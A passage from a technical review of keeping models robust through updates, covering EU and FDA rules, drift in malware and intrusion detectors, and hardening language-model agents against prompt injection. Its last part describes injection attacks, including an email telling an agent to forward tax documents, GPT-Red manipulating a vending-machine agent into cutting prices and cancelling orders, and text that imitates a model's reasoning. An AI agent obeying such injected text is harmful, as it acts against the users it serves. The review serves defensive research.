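An update can also harm systems that use the model's output. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European research centre on regulation, describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates a patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after surgery. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but it also changes what a "high-risk" score means. The alarm system may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed it.

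### When attackers supply the training samples

Retraining against real attacks uses material that attackers made, which gives them an opportunity to poison the training data. If an attacker can get malicious files labeled "harmless" into the training set, the retrained model may learn to let similar files through.

The risk is greatest when the defender learns from very few samples. Continual Adversarial Defense, described in the previous section, needs only ten altered images per class, and its suggested sources include web crawlers and users. An attacker who gets two mislabelled images into that set corrupts a fifth of the samples for that class.

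Some kinds of model are more robust to false labels than others. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) compared ten kinds of malware classifier after flipping some of their training labels. A multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, and a support vector machine held up best, while a random forest did worst. The perceptron's initial accuracy was within 1% of the best model's, so choosing it for its robustness would sacrifice little accuracy. The study did not test an attacker who feeds in samples over a series of updates.

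Such an attacker may not need false labels. The l-infinity update that removed most of Dai and colleagues' protection against warps used correctly labelled images. Someone planning to use warps could therefore send many l-infinity attacks first and wait for a hurried update. Replaying the old attacks during training would prevent most of the damage.

Other precautions are to check labels by a method that doesn't depend on the deployed model, to limit how many samples any one source can contribute, and to test each new version on data that outsiders can't influence. Without an independent check of the labels, if a detector mistakes a malicious file for a harmless one, the next version may be trained to repeat the mistake.

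### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs its model as an online service can replace it for every user at once. It can't do that for a camera without a network connection, or for weights that people have already downloaded. Attackers can keep targeting these old copies and can also use them to build attacks on the new version, since attacks built on one hardened model tend to work on another.

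For such copies, resistance to unknown attacks at release matters more than fast retraining. Dai and colleagues' score penalty is useful here because most of its benefit came before any update.

EU law recognises the difficulty in one narrow context, a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent. A recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that providers should respond when people get around their safeguards. But the response only has to be reasonable for the system, taking into account how the provider released it, for example as open source.

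### How the law treats an update

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include tools that screen job applicants and some AI in medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Where appropriate, they must include measures against adversarial examples and data poisoning. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and names no particular attacks, although it requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in these provisions and expect difficulties applying them.

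The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety law. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

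Once the rules apply, the main question about an update will be whether it is a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which the provider can carry out without an outside body for most Annex III uses. CERRE notes that if another company makes the modification, it takes on the provider's obligations. A customer who retrains a purchased system could therefore become legally responsible for it.

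Article 43 exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release from a new assessment, if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them. Recital 128 describes such learning as automatic adaptation, which may not cover engineers who retrain a model after reading about a new attack. They might still avoid a new assessment if the original one included a plan for such retraining. But planning for an attack family that nobody has thought of is hard, so the plan would have to specify a procedure and limits on the results instead of the attack.

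In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to tell routine updates from substantial modifications. CERRE, whose project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, suggests asking whether an update significantly affects properties such as bias or robustness. It also cites the EU's general guide to product rules, which says a manufacturer need not repeat tests for aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This rule makes more sense for a machine with a new motor than for a neural network, because retraining a network on one attack can change its response to all the others, and the only way to find out is to repeat the tests.

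The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. The plan includes a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews it when the manufacturer applies to market the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a separate submission for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point out that some modifications still require a new submission.

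For example, a plan for a scanner's image classifier might allow fine-tuning against newly published attacks as long as the architecture and medical purpose stay the same. The protocol could require the manufacturer to rerun all earlier attacks and reject any version that loses protection against any one of them on more than 1% of test images. The FDA would have to accept these terms, but the manufacturer could settle them before it needed an urgent update.

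### Freezing or updating

An owner who freezes a tested model knows how it failed in testing, and other systems can rely on its behaviour. Attackers can't poison a model that no longer learns. Freezing can also save legal work, since the EU exemption for older systems ends when the design changes significantly. The exemption gives some owners a reason to put off changes that would make their systems safer.

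But a frozen model doesn't improve as attackers learn more about it. Leaving Dai and colleagues' l2-hardened network unchanged would have preserved its resistance to l2 changes, but an attacker who knew about warps could have fooled it on nearly every image.

Whether to replace a network with its updated version should depend on what the update is for. If no new attack has appeared, a gain of 0.9 points is a poor reason to switch when 6.3% of images lose protection. The case for switching is much stronger after the discovery of warps. After an update that replayed the l2 attack, the network resisted both l2 changes and warps on about half of the images. Before the update, it resisted both on at most about 2%, so at most that share could lose protection against an attacker who can use either.

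## How fast malware and intrusion detectors age

Companies routinely retrain their malware detectors because they can't leave them unchanged for long. Malware authors keep changing their programs, partly to get past detectors, and ordinary software changes too. New data therefore gradually stops resembling the data the detector learned from, which researchers call concept drift. Researchers have measured what happens without regular retraining.

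### Changes that keep a program working

Malware altered to evade a detector must still run and do its damage, whereas an altered photograph only has to look right. Many Android detectors convert an app into a list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the app has a certain feature, such as a permission, a call to a system function or a network address. An attacker can change this list only by editing the app, so they can't freely flip the entries that would help most. Malware that sends texts to premium-rate numbers needs permission to send texts, so that entry has to stay at 1. Adding features is easier because extra code need not change the app's behaviour, but one piece of code may add several features at once. Many possible lists therefore don't correspond to any working app.

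*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives four conditions for a realistic edit. An attacker must be able to make the edit in practice, and it must preserve the malicious behaviour, look plausible to a person inspecting the app and survive any clean-up before the detector runs. The threat model is then a list of permitted edits instead of a norm bound. Adversarial training works as it does for images, except that it searches for the worst combination of permitted edits.

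Network traffic has similar constraints. An intrusion detector often works from a summary of each connection, with features such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. Attackers control what their own machines send but not how the victim's machine replies. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, therefore let the attacker change only 42 of 82 features. The features must also be consistent with each other. For example, bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. When Zaro altered features without enforcing such rules, 74% to 93% of the resulting records broke them, depending on the attack.

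A detector hardened against one list of edits can fail when attackers use edits that aren't on the list. McFadden and colleagues hardened seven types of Android detector using half of the edits in their collection. Their strongest attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half and 91.3% of the time when it could use the whole collection.

### Accuracy over the years

In 2018, published detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

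F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed in *TESSERACT* that the usual way of testing inflated these scores. Researchers had mixed apps from all dates before splitting them into training and test sets, so a detector could learn from apps newer than those in its test set and from close relatives of the test malware. Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious, then trained on those from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 and 2016. Compared with mixed dates, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.58 for one well-known linear classifier and from 0.83 to 0.32 for a random forest.

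They also introduced a measure of performance over time, the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the F1 in month k of N months,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [ f(k) + f(k + 1) ] / 2,

where the sum runs from month 1 to month N − 1. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. Over 24 months, the linear classifier had an AUT of 0.58 and a neural network had 0.64, although the linear classifier did better in the first few months.

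Later datasets cover a much longer period. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated the detectors. These are the results for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees:

| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
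| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Nearly all of the decline came from missed malware. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022 and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. These drops may be partly an artefact, because the dataset has relatively little malware from 2017 and from 2023 onwards, and F1 tends to fall when malware is scarce. But the share of malware missed, which doesn't depend on how common malware is, also rose to almost two thirds.

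Other recent studies find similar declines. In *McNdroid*, by Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), LightGBM trained on 2013 apps had an F1 of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 for 2016–2017 and 0.36 for 2018–2025. Combining three kinds of data about each app, including its behaviour while running, raised the 2018–2025 figure to 0.48. *Moirae* (2026) reports that a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.46% accuracy in 2017 to 61.50% in 2021. The paper's own system, which uses AI agents and is not trained on past malware samples, stayed between about 87% and 92%. This is promising, but the models behind such agents may have learned about malware from those years.

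These figures don't give a single rate of ageing. All four studies drew their apps from the same archive, AndroZoo, and their results also depend on how malware is defined. McFadden and colleagues' detectors misclassified 63.8% of 2022 malware when two antivirus programs had to flag an app for it to be labelled malware, but 46.9% when four had to.

### New families and changes within old ones

Malware can get past an old detector because someone has edited a known program or because it belongs to a family the detector has never seen. Haque and colleagues found 1,380 families in their data, but only ten appeared in every year through 2024. More than 150,000 malicious apps, roughly two fifths of the total, had no family label. Most of the ten lasting families kept fairly stable features, but a few, such as umpay, changed abruptly. This suggests that new families cause much of the detectors'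 decline, but a missing label doesn't prove that an app is new, and the study doesn't divide the errors by cause.

Changes within families also matter. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell apart the five largest families in another Android collection, so no new families could appear. A small neural network trained only on the earliest samples averaged 82.5% accuracy, compared with 96.7% when they retrained it on every new batch. In *AndroTruth* (2025), which also keeps the set of families fixed, one system trained on samples from before 2020 named the right family for only 11.5% of later ones, though a shortage of training data probably contributed. Neither experiment separates deliberate evasion from ordinary updates to the malware.

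Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless apps also changed, moving further from the 2013 pattern than those of malware did. In Haque and colleagues' tests, however, changes in harmless apps didn't lead to more false alarms.

### Using a robustness score as a forecast

New attacks are scarce, so some researchers alter known ones to use as substitutes. Zaro planned to do this and added some unseen attack types only to check that the substitutes behaved like new attacks. The substitutes behaved differently, and that difference became the subject of the study.

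The data came from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of network traffic, with attacks grouped into six families. Zaro trained four detectors and set each one's alarm threshold to flag about 1% of harmless traffic. To measure robustness, Zaro trained the detectors on all six families and then tested them on altered versions of these attacks. The largest alteration used in the robustness score roughly doubled the value of a typical feature.

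For the other test, Zaro removed one family from the training data, retrained the detector on harmless traffic and the other five families, and reset the threshold. Zaro then measured how much of the missing family the detector caught, and repeated this for each family, giving six results per detector. Only the attack type is new, since the network and the method of recording traffic stay the same. The table shows averages over five runs, in percent, with the four largest families listed separately.

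| Detector | Altered known attacks | Unseen DoS | Unseen DDoS | Unseen port scan | Unseen password guessing | All six unseen | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 48.1 | 57.3 | 76.2 | 23.5 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 40.2 | 59.5 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9 | 4.3 | 100.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 25.8 | 65.0 |
| Transformer | 94.6 | 3.8 | 100.0 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 22.8 | 71.8 |

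(DoS attacks flood a service with requests, and DDoS attacks do so from many machines at once.)

The transformer missed 77% of new attacks on average, compared with the roughly 5% expected if its robustness score were used as a forecast. The score is also a poor guide for choosing between detectors. The random forest and XGBoost, both built from decision trees, were equally robust, but the random forest caught almost twice as many unseen attacks.

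For the two tree-based detectors, Zaro used an exact method on a sample of attacks and proved that at least 99.8% stayed detectable under every permitted alteration. A better search for alterations would therefore not close the gap, because this robustness applies near known attacks and a new family can be very different from them. All four detectors caught unseen DDoS attacks, probably because these resemble the DoS attacks in the training data.

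Results for a new attack family could also vary by chance. In five runs with different random samples of training data and different starting values, the random forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans twice and only 23% to 26% the other three times.

The size of the gap depends on how one averages the families, two of which had only 221 and 32 test records. Averaging only the four largest families gives gaps of 24 to 66 points, and weighting families by number of records gives 15 to 57. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the gaps for three of the detectors were 16.5, 28.1 and 67.9 points. Enforcing consistency between the altered features did not change the conclusion.

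None of the four detectors had adversarial training, so the study doesn't show whether hardening helps or hurts against new families. It does show that a robustness score isn't enough to tell. For example, Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, hardened a group of detectors and cut the average success rate of attacks from 41% to 3%. The attacks were altered samples built on a substitute model, so the 3% is weak evidence of how the detectors would handle an attack type missing from the training data. Zaro recommends reporting robustness to altered samples and detection of new attack types separately, which takes only a few extra training runs.

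### When to retrain and what to label

Retraining on a fixed schedule is the simplest approach, but someone has to label the new samples. Active learning reduces this work by having analysts label only the samples likely to improve the detector most, usually those it classifies with the least confidence. *Trident* (2026) describes it as the main technique against drift, but a costly one because it needs experts. Pendlebury and colleagues compared labelling budgets for their linear classifier, updating it every month for two years. The working days in the table are based on an estimate they cite, that an average company can label 80 samples a day.

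| Share of new apps labelled | Labels | Working days | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.577 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.708 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.782 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 90 | 0.796 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 225 | 0.821 |
| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.818 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half of the benefit of labelling everything, and labelling 5% gave about 85%. Labelling everything would take 900 working days, more than there are in the two years. Quarantining uncertain apps instead, without retraining, gave an AUT of 0.717 but left 10,283 apps for someone to check, about 129 days of work.

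Active learning slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Kamol and colleagues tested a 2023 method by Yizheng Chen and others with 400 new labels a month, which take five days to produce at 80 a day. Its F1 score was 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 on apps from 2016–2017 and 0.71 on apps from 2018–2025. A different adaptation method with the same number of labels ended at 0.21. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the original study, also found that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

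These experiments may overstate the benefit of retraining, because they use labels that had time to stabilize. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to become stable, so an owner who used them to retrain a detector every month would train on some wrong labels. The experiments also don't show that a month is the best interval. Pendlebury and colleagues chose it so that most test periods would have at least 1,000 apps.

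Drift-triggered retraining updates the detector only when the data appear to have changed. The most direct trigger would be a rise in errors, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that measuring errors requires true labels, which usually arrive late. Berruz Chungata and colleagues instead used triggers that need no labels. Their best trigger draws a boundary around a batch of 50 samples and divides the number outside it by the number inside. If 5 samples fall outside in one batch and 15 in the next, the ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.43, which would trigger retraining at a threshold of 0.2.

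With this trigger, their neural network averaged 94.9% accuracy, compared with 96.7% when retrained on every batch, and needed about 65% fewer retrainings. However, they tuned both the classifiers and the triggers using test results, which a real owner could not do. They also didn't compare the trigger with a fixed schedule that retrains equally rarely, such as on every third batch, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from good timing. The uneven decline in Haque and colleagues' data suggests that timing matters, but the trigger mainly saves computation, and analysts' time usually costs more.

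Ordinary updates can weaken a hardened detector, whatever their schedule. McFadden and colleagues followed their detectors for three years. Where they used active learning, they added 400 new labels a month. The table gives an AUT-style score for F1 and the success rate of an attacker with full access to the original detector.

| Detector | F1 over time | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.267 | 99.9% |
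| Active learning | 0.498 | 98.2% |
| Hardened, never updated | 0.295 | 0.1% |
| Hardened, then active learning | 0.479 | 19.4% |
| Hardened, then active learning with altered malware | 0.490 | 0.6% |

Active learning alone kept the detector more current but gave almost no protection against evasive edits. Hardening alone protected against those edits but didn't keep the detector current. Including altered malware in every update preserved both benefits, much as replay did for image classifiers. But the attacker used the same strategy for all three years, so the 0.6% figure is too optimistic for an opponent who adapts or finds new kinds of edit.

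The evidence is strongest for active learning when labelling is the main cost, and a fixed monthly check is a reasonable default for deciding when to use it. But if analysts label only the samples the detector is uncertain about, they may miss a new malware family that it confidently classifies as harmless. Spending part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen samples would give them some chance of finding it.

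## Hardening language models against injected instructions

Many language models now work as agents, which read emails, web pages and files for a user and call tools, for example to send a message or run a program. Anyone who can write in one of those sources can hide an instruction there in the hope that the agent follows it. This attack is known as prompt injection. Developers harden agents much as researchers harden image classifiers, by finding attacks and training on them. But searching for attacks is harder with text than with images, and what counts as a good response to an attack is also different.

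### How text differs from images

An attacker can brighten an image's pixel by one step out of 255 and check whether the loss has risen, but text consists of tokens, which can only be swapped or added whole. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker who may add 20 of them has about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Gradients can suggest which swaps to try, but the search still takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG, a well-known method of this kind, evaluates the model hundreds of thousands of times to produce a single attack.

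No mathematical norm separates small changes to a text from large ones. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while three extra paragraphs at the bottom of a web page may make no difference to its readers. Threat models for injections therefore mostly limit where the attacker can write. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) lets the attacker change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not files the agent is supposed to trust, such as the user's standing instructions.

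The right response is different too. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants harmful help, so the model can simply refuse. In a prompt injection hidden in outside material, the user has done nothing wrong. If someone asks an agent to summarise unread emails and one of them contains an instruction to forward tax documents, the agent should ignore the instruction and still write the summary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, express this as a reward:

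r = U · (1 − A).

U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't. A is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that stops work at the first suspicious email gets 0, the same as one that forwards the documents.

A defence can look very effective if nobody measures how many of the users' tasks the model still completes. In one test by He and colleagues, a small unprotected model obeyed the injection 46.19% of the time and completed 31.90% of the users' tasks. A filter that discards any suspicious tool output cut the rate of obeying the injection to 0.24%, but it also cut task completion to 16.19%.

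### Training on altered embeddings

The cost of searching through tokens held back early attempts at adversarial training. One method from 2024, R2D2, trained directly against GCG attacks and saved time by updating them only every few steps. Xhonneux and colleagues avoided tokens altogether. A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. These numbers can change by small amounts, so the gradient method for images works again:

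δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + α · sign(∇ log f(ŷ | x + δₜ)).

Here x is the list of embeddings for a harmful request, δ is the alteration, ŷ is the harmful answer the attacker wants, and f gives the probability of that answer. An l2 limit, set at 5% to 10% of an average embedding's size, keeps each embedding close to the original. Training then minimises

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(yᵤ | xᵤ).

The first term makes a refusal y more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third uses ordinary requests xᵤ with good answers yᵤ, so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

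Each attack that Xhonneux and colleagues used in training took ten forward and ten backward passes, compared with 2,565 forward and five backward passes for R2D2. Their whole training run used 299 times less computing than R2D2's. An altered embedding generally doesn't correspond to any real token, so an attacker couldn't type one, but the training also protected five small models against attacks written in real text.

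The tests used only 40 harmful requests and no injections. Training always used the same short refusal as the safe answer, which would be the wrong response to teach an agent that has to read email. R2D2 shows the risk, since it often refused harmless requests phrased in the same style as the harmful ones.

### Training on templated injections

StruQ and SecAlign, two early defenses against injected instructions, train models on attacks built from templates. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains that both methods put special markers around the user's instruction and the outside data, and remove any such markers that appear within the data so that an attacker can't forge them. The model then learns to follow only the instruction in the trusted position.

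In one example from *SecAlign* (2024), the user asks for a Python function, and the data describe what it should do: "Determine whether a number is prime." The training program adds a second request to the data, asking whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred response is the function, and the rejected response is an answer about dinosaurs. No person has to write or label anything, because the program creates the attack by joining two pieces of text. About 90% of the training attacks only add a request like this. The other 10% first pretend that the model has already finished the user's task.

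StruQ trains the model only to produce the good response. SecAlign also makes the bad response less likely, much as the second term in Xhonneux and colleagues' loss does. Both methods reduced the success of handwritten attacks to nearly 0%, and SecAlign did the same for GCG.

Later tests were less favourable. He and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, on a version of the open model Llama with 8 billion weights. Five kinds of prewritten attack succeeded 0.81% of the time on average, compared with 13.48% without the defence. They then ran a search that kept rewriting its attack, with up to 248 attempts per task, on 40 tasks they had picked because simple attacks worked on another model. The search hijacked the hardened model on five tasks and the undefended one on seven, so most of the protection was gone. Meta-SecAlign also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model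 completed from 40.21% to 29.90%.

### GPT-Red and self-play

Human testers can supply more varied attacks than templates, but too few for large-scale training. OpenAI therefore trained a language model, GPT-Red, to write them, and announced it in July 2026. GPT-Red learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different things and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It played against several other language models, the defenders, which were learning at the same time. One round went like this:

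1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a place where an outsider could write, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the draft.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
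4. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists and finishes the original task.

As the defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, it succeeded less often, and GPT-Red had to find another. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that training against an attacker that kept learning made defenders more robust than training against one that didn't. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

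OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes a test of GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition that it had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack against the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Some of that lead comes from testing drafts on the target. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the humans when it had to submit a single attack, and did much better when it could try its drafts first.

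After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a costly new item and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, as it had done with weaker versions of GPT-Red for several releases. One of those versions found a new type of attack, in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning so that the model mistakes it for its own thoughts. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the conversation itself instead of in outside material. OpenAI says the model lost none of its ordinary abilities, but the announcement gives no figures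 for this.

### Results against other attackers

A failure rate of 0.05% means that one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, but this rate applies only to attacks from the same source as the training attacks. Image classifiers that collapse during single-step training also resist the attack they were trained on, while failing against others. So complete a collapse is unlikely here because GPT-Red's attacks are far more varied than a one-step attack, but tests with attacks from other sources are needed to measure how much of the resistance carries over.

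Wallace and colleagues ran several tests of GPT-5.6:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Imitated reasoning | GPT-Red | 4.1% |
| Competition scenarios, new attacks | GPT-Red | under 4% |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole field of work kept out of training | Mostly GPT-Red | 11% to almost 50% |
| Competition attacks from 2025 | People | 0% |

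The fourth row is the best evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks, and its failure rates are hundreds of times higher than 0.05%. The comparison is a bit unfair, because these tests include the strongest attacks that GPT-Red found, while GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker ones. Some apparent failures are also grading errors. But grading errors probably can't explain all of a failure rate of almost half, and Wallace and colleagues don't suggest that they do.

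The 0% in the last row is less impressive than it looks because people wrote those attacks for older models and couldn't revise them after seeing GPT-5.6. None of the five tests lets people adapt their attacks to the finished model, the way Nasr and colleagues adapted theirs to the twelve defences they defeated. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

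More recent models score higher still. Bao Yilong (2026), of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reported figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document published in October. GPT-6 Sol, the version for paying users, resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-ranking instructions and 97.13% of injections hidden in outside material, so almost 3% of those injections succeeded. OpenAI again used GPT-Red's method for the tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a security company, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, but its attacks come from outside the developers' own training.

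### When better attacks train a weaker model

In November 2026, He et al. tested whether a stronger attacker produces a stronger defender. They used two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which are language models that learn to write injections by reinforcement learning. They ran each tool on 560 tasks, collected every attack that worked, and trained models to resist them. Then they tested the models on tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks that neither tool had supplied.

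Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the training tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the model's highest hijack rate across the three new attacks was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

The test used the same 40 easily attacked tasks as the test of Meta-SecAlign, so these percentages don't measure how often attacks succeed in general. Each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The table also has results for Llama, for supervised training (in which the model copies recorded good behaviour), and for PIPETTE, the method that He and colleagues propose. All figures are percentages.

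| Model and training | Hijacked: RL-Hammer | Hijacked: PISmith | Hijacked: PIPETTE | Ordinary tasks done: RL-Hammer | Ordinary tasks done: PISmith | Ordinary tasks done: PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 | 54.6 | 60.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen, supervised | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 49.5 | 53.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama, reinforcement | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 35.1 |
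| Llama, supervised | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 29.9 |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced a weaker model than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four cases and a stronger one in the other, but only the first difference is large. The other three are differences of only one or two tasks. In the first case, the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks also completed fewer ordinary tasks, so part of its advantage may come from doing less. The results show that a tool's success rate is a poor guide to how useful its attacks will be for training, but they don't show that more successful tools produce worse attacks for training.

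Before hardening, Qwen completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks and Llama 40.2%. The supervised Llama models therefore completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the original with either of the older tools, which makes their low hijack rates much less attractive.

### Repeated techniques and a reward for new ones

He and colleagues think the older tools kept using the same few techniques. Once an attacker finds a technique that works, it can earn the full reward repeatedly by applying it to new tasks. A thousand such attacks may teach the defender to resist only that technique. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing a sentence or adding irrelevant text.

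To measure how varied the attack techniques were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then reduced these descriptions to 32 basic techniques, such as pretending that the user's task is finished or disguising an instruction as routine workflow data. A second language model scored how well the known techniques explain a given attack, from 0 to 1.

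If a tool keeps finding useful techniques, its list should explain a growing share of unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score on one set of unseen attacks levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen and 0.35 with Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising or drifted down after the first two rounds.

PIPETTE's attacker gets an extra reward for novelty:

bonus = S · (1 − E).

S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is the score for how well known techniques explain it. A successful attack with a score of 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.1, while one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns no bonus, so the attacker gains nothing by writing strange nonsense. Every 25 training steps, the program adds new techniques to the list and keeps the old ones, so a new technique soon earns only a small bonus, and so does returning to an old one.

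With this reward, the score on unseen attacks reached about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama. PIPETTE's attacks also produced the lowest hijack rate in every row of the table. PIPETTE had the highest success rate of the three tools, at 70.54% of the training tasks for Qwen, so its attacks were more varied without being less successful. However, the tools also differed in how many attacks they collected and how they sampled them, and He et al. don't claim to have proved that repetition caused the difference. They also haven't checked the language model's judgements against people's.

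OpenAI also found that GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow class of attacks when they trained against a single defender. To address this, it used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns, so that it doesn't become safe by giving up. The agent learns to make two checks before each action: whether the latest tool output contains an instruction, and whether the action it plans serves the user's request. A single reward at the end of a long task doesn't show which step went wrong, so training also scores each token y:

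score(y) = log [ p(y | told to ignore the injection) / p(y | told to follow it) ].

If a token has a probability of 0.6 when someone tells the agent to ignore the injection and 0.1 when someone tells it to obey, the token's score is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes it more likely. A token that fits the attacker's goal gets a negative score. Developers can calculate these scores because they know exactly where the injection is during training, but the finished agent has to work without that information.

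With both changes, Qwen completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks and Llama 41.24%, slightly more than before hardening. The rewriting search hijacked Llama on one of 40 tasks, compared with five with Meta-SecAlign. On Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, the search succeeded on two tasks, compared with 28 before hardening and 12 with SecOPD, another training method. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, successes fell from 37 to four.

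These results are good, but the attacks were fairly modest. The language model that rewrote them had only 4 billion weights. Its instructions didn't describe how PIPETTE works, so the attacks weren't tailored to the defence, unlike those Tramèr and colleagues used on image defences. PIPETTE's attacker also trained only against the original model, so it couldn't find weaknesses that appear after hardening.

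### From a new attack to a shipped fix

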